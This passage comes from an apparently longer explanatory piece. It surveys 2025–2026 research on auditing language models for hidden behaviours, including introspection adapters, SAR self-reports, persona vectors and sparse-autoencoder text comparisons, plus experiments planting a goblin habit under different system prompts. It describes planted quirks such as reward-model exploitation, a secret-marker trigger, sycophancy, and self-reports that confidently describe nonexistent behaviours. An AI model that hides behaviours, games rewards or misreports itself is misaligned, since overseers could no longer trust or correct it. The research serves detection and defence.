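Some fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour, though not reliably. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to train this ability in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of models with known behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and trained a single adapter that makes each model describe its own behaviour when asked. A developer can attach the same adapter to a model whose behaviour is unknown, if it was fine-tuned from the same base.

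The AuditBench agent succeeded 59 percent of the time when it used this adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

Two further tests more closely resemble the situation of a developer with a real product. One model had 52 planted behaviours, all of them ways to get high scores from a flawed reward model. Its answers reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the goal that connected them. In the other test, the behaviour was already in the base model when the team trained the adapter, and the share of answers that reported it fell from 22–26 percent to 8–10 percent. A quirk that a company's models have had for several generations would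 present much the same difficulty.

A trained reporter can also describe quirks that don't exist. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on seven planted behaviours and one control in Qwen3-14B. The adapter did very well on some behaviours and failed completely on others that seemed similar. It always detected a model that slips French phrases into its English answers, but never one that switches to French altogether. When it failed, its answers seldom indicated that nothing was unusual. For two of the behaviours, at least 99 percent of its answers confidently described a quirk that the model didn't have.

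Their alternative, called SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model using that model's fine-tuning data. It subtracts the model's average internal activity on ordinary prompts from its average on the fine-tuning prompts, and treats the difference as the direction of what the model learned. It then trains the adapter to keep the activity close to that direction while the model answers questions about itself. Another part of the training stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should be describing that behaviour.

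SAR had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and 29 percent of its answers described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59 percent for the adapter. The hit rate counts a question as a success if any of five answers is right, so a model that gave the right description in only 19 percent of its answers could score about 0.65 (1 − 0.81⁵). Someone reading the answers would still have to sort true reports from false ones.

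One result suggests that SAR doesn't simply repeat its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to a model at five stages of training to answer in French after a secret marker. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model learned the behaviour and above 0.50 afterwards, although the training data was the same throughout.

The goblin habit would have been harder to find with SAR, because SAR's direction is an average over the fine-tuning data. A commercial model's post-training data covers thousands of tasks, so a few creature metaphors would barely affect that average. SAR might work better on a single component of the training, such as the highest-scoring rollouts for the Nerdy reward, but Kutsyk and Zieliński didn't test that.

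### Reading internal activity

A developer can also measure a trait from the model's internal activity, without asking the model anything. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain, the method starts with prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that suppress it. A judge discards answers that don't behave as intended, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

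persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To score a new response, a developer can measure how far its activity points along the vector. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activity is (5, 2) for playful responses and (2, −2) for plain ones. The vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A response with activity (4, 1) scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 3.2. Playful responses average 4.6 on this scale and plain ones −0.4, so this response is fairly playful.

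The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors and notes that a developer needs only a plain description of a trait to build one. A developer could plot the average playfulness score for each model version and personality every day. This would cover every wording and language without a judge having to read each response. Scoring a response takes one small calculation if the serving software records the model's activations. Otherwise, the developer has to run the logged text through the model again.

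But the developer must choose the trait in advance, as with text search. A playfulness score might have risen along with mentions of goblins, but OpenAI had asked for playfulness in the Nerdy personality, so the rise would have looked like success. The score would also rise whenever more users asked for jokes.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted usable persona vectors from the open model OLMo-3 after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding vectors from early in pretraining to the finished assistant's activity still changed its behaviour. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean the same direction. A developer who tracks a trait across releases should therefore rebuild the vector for each model, which takes about 100 generated answers. The vector for humour, the trait closest to the goblins, barely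 worked even at the end of pretraining. These experiments used vectors to change a model's behaviour, so they don't show how well a vector would detect a rare trait in logs.

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose a trait. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each position in the list, called a feature, tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to compare collections of text. They run every text through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active. For each feature they calculate

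difference = share of texts in collection A with the feature − share in collection B

This is a vocabulary scan that uses concepts instead of words, and it needs the same correction for many tests. Because the reader processes only text, the method works on logs from any model, and an outsider can use it on public conversations. Jiang and colleagues found that having a language model read and compare the same texts cost two to eight times as much. The reader's results can also be reused, so a developer could process each month's sample once and compare it with every later month's.

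They applied it to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. From GPT-4.1 on, the models increasingly ended their replies with a personalised offer to explore a detail further, a habit that Sheahan's judges also found in ChatGPT's logs. In role-play, the models personified objects more with each generation, and GPT-5 almost always did. Nobody planted these habits, so the study can't show which habits the method missed.

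Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 training examples from Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, for features of prompts that tended to occur with unrelated features of responses. They found that prompts with mathematics and lists tended to occur with a response feature for "hope", because many of the solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for odd correlations did not find this one.

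The team then tested Tülu 3 and confirmed that it had learned the phrase. It used the phrase most when answering multi-part questions that involved a character, including some about programming. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. It isn't clear whether Tülu's developers wanted the new model to learn it. OpenAI proposed that the goblins also spread through examples written by another model, but in Tülu's case anyone can check the data.

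A sparse autoencoder can find only the concepts it has learned. The company that trained this one also removed many features related to harmful content, and the service that runs it accepts at most 2,048 tokens per text. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the autoencoder was about as accurate as the simpler language-model method but described differences at a lower level, such as more "|" characters where the other method reported more tables. In AuditBench, where the agent read features from the suspect model's own activity, sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

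The next table sets out what each method requires.

| Method | Access | Main cost | Does someone have to name the habit first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison (Pope and colleagues) | Answers from both models | About $0.09 per hypothesis | No |
| Investigating agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Conversation with the model; weights for some tools | 25,000 tokens written per run | No |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Weights | Hundreds of fine-tuned models, once per base model | No |
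| SAR (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | Weights and fine-tuning data | Up to 200 training steps per model | No |
| Persona vector (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Weights and internal activity | About 100 answers to build, then very little | Yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder comparison (Jiang and colleagues) | Text, plus a reader model | One pass of each text through the reader | No |

### Planting goblins under different system prompts

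Controlled training can also test an explanation for a habit. OpenAI attributed the spread of its models' goblin habit to the Nerdy reward, but reported no comparison of models trained with and without that reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted a goblin habit to see what makes a habit spread.

The researchers had a small model answer thousands of ordinary questions with an instruction to include the word "goblin", and kept the answers that included it. They then fine-tuned models on those answers, each under one of 15 system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", various characters and the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They did the same for sycophancy, concise reasoning and reward hacking. The four behaviors, 15 prompts and two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) produced 120 fine-tuned models.

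For each one, the team measured how narrowly the habit had stayed with its training prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

They theorize that a model has a default persona, the one it adopts with no system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should change the default too, so the habit spreads to other prompts. To measure closeness before any fine-tuning, they put each system prompt before the same 10,000 web texts, averaged the model's internal activity, and calculated how far that average was from the average with no system prompt.

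The prediction held up fairly well. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit was confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can be used to rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, but not to predict how common the habit will be elsewhere.

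The extent to which the goblin habit spread beyond its training prompt varied widely. At one extreme, Llama learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" and did so in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others. At the other, a model learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt, and the gap between that prompt and others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared almost entirely under the prompt used in training.

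This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Narrowness is measured as a difference in percentage points, so a habit can be narrow and still appear under other prompts. In one set of experiments, averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8 percent of answers under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others, a ratio of about 160. The ratio in ChatGPT's traffic was about 78. A rate of 0.4 percent is 400 answers per 100,000, which users of a popular product would notice. (Some of those answers may have mentioned goblins appropriately. The team doesn't give the rate before training, so we can't tell how many.) The experiments therefore fit the steep difference between personalities in OpenAI's production data, but fit less well with its statement that goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

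The order of training matters too. In another experiment, the team first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued training under one of the three prompts. The table shows the share of answers that mention goblins.

| Goblin training | Under the later training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
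| No system prompt, then later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the spread in the last row was already there after the first stage, so the goblin figures are weak evidence on their own. Mixed pairs are better evidence. Sycophancy trained in the second stage also spread more widely if goblins had been trained in the first, with its narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Training the model to produce the same text under the Nerdy prompt as under the default, using web pages with no goblins in them, had a similar effect on later habits. It reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6 points, but that of goblins only from 61.9 to 51.3.

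These results suggest that developers should check most closely any reward that applies with no system prompt, or a bland one, because its side effects will probably reach every user. A habit learned under a distinctive personality will be concentrated there, so developers need to log which personality was in use and count the habit separately for each one. A habit that is about equally common under every prompt more likely comes from general training data than from a specialised reward.

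GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even without a Nerdy personality. If the creature examples in its SFT data carried no personality prompt, they would have trained the default persona directly, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the habit would then spread widely. That makes the reuse of rollouts a more convincing explanation for the later goblins than transfer from the Nerdy reward alone, but OpenAI hasn't said which prompts accompanied the examples.

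Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain a habit by penalising the model during training for changing its answers when there is no system prompt. For the goblin habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant", this cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer could use the same penalty when training a personality, though the remaining rates would be very high for a real product.

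### How far the results carry over

The planted habit of using the word "goblin" was far stronger than the real one in OpenAI's models. Every training answer contained the word, and the fine-tuned models used it in most of their answers under the training prompt. The habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward that only tended to favour the word. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for reward hacking, so nobody has yet shown that a slight bias in a reward spreads in the same way.

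Stronger quirks are also much easier to find. If a habit appears in 60 percent of answers, four answers give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it appears in 33 of every 100,000, that takes about 9,000 answers. An AuditBench agent that spent all of its 25,000 tokens on 50-token questions could ask 500, which would give it about a 15 percent chance of seeing a goblin at that rate. If it happened to use the Nerdy prompt, where goblins were about 27 times as common as average, the chance would be about 99 percent. An agent may therefore be good at finding quirks that depend on a prompt it can guess, but it would still have to realise that a single goblin was part of a pattern.

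Test models also usually have only one planted quirk, whereas a company's new model differs from the previous one in thousands of ways, most of them intended. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make its effects easier to find than those of ordinary training. A comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 would probably list many differences in tone, length and formatting before it listed references to goblins. Even for the model that assumed its user was a woman, side effects of fine-tuning took up much of the reports.

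The models are also small by current standards, mostly between 4 and 70 billion parameters (weights). Some methods may work better on larger models. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters reported correctly 37.7 percent of the time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3 percent on one with 14 billion. But a method's rank on one set of models doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. In AuditBench, most of the tools stopped helping on the hardest group of models.

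None of these studies hid a quirk as rare as the goblins in a large set of realistic conversations. Such a test would be easy to run for methods that read logs. Researchers could take 200,000 ordinary answers, rewrite 20 of them to mention a raccoon unnecessarily, and see which methods detect it. Testing methods that need the model itself would require fine-tuning a model with the quirk in perhaps one training example in a thousand, along with enough other changes to hide it.
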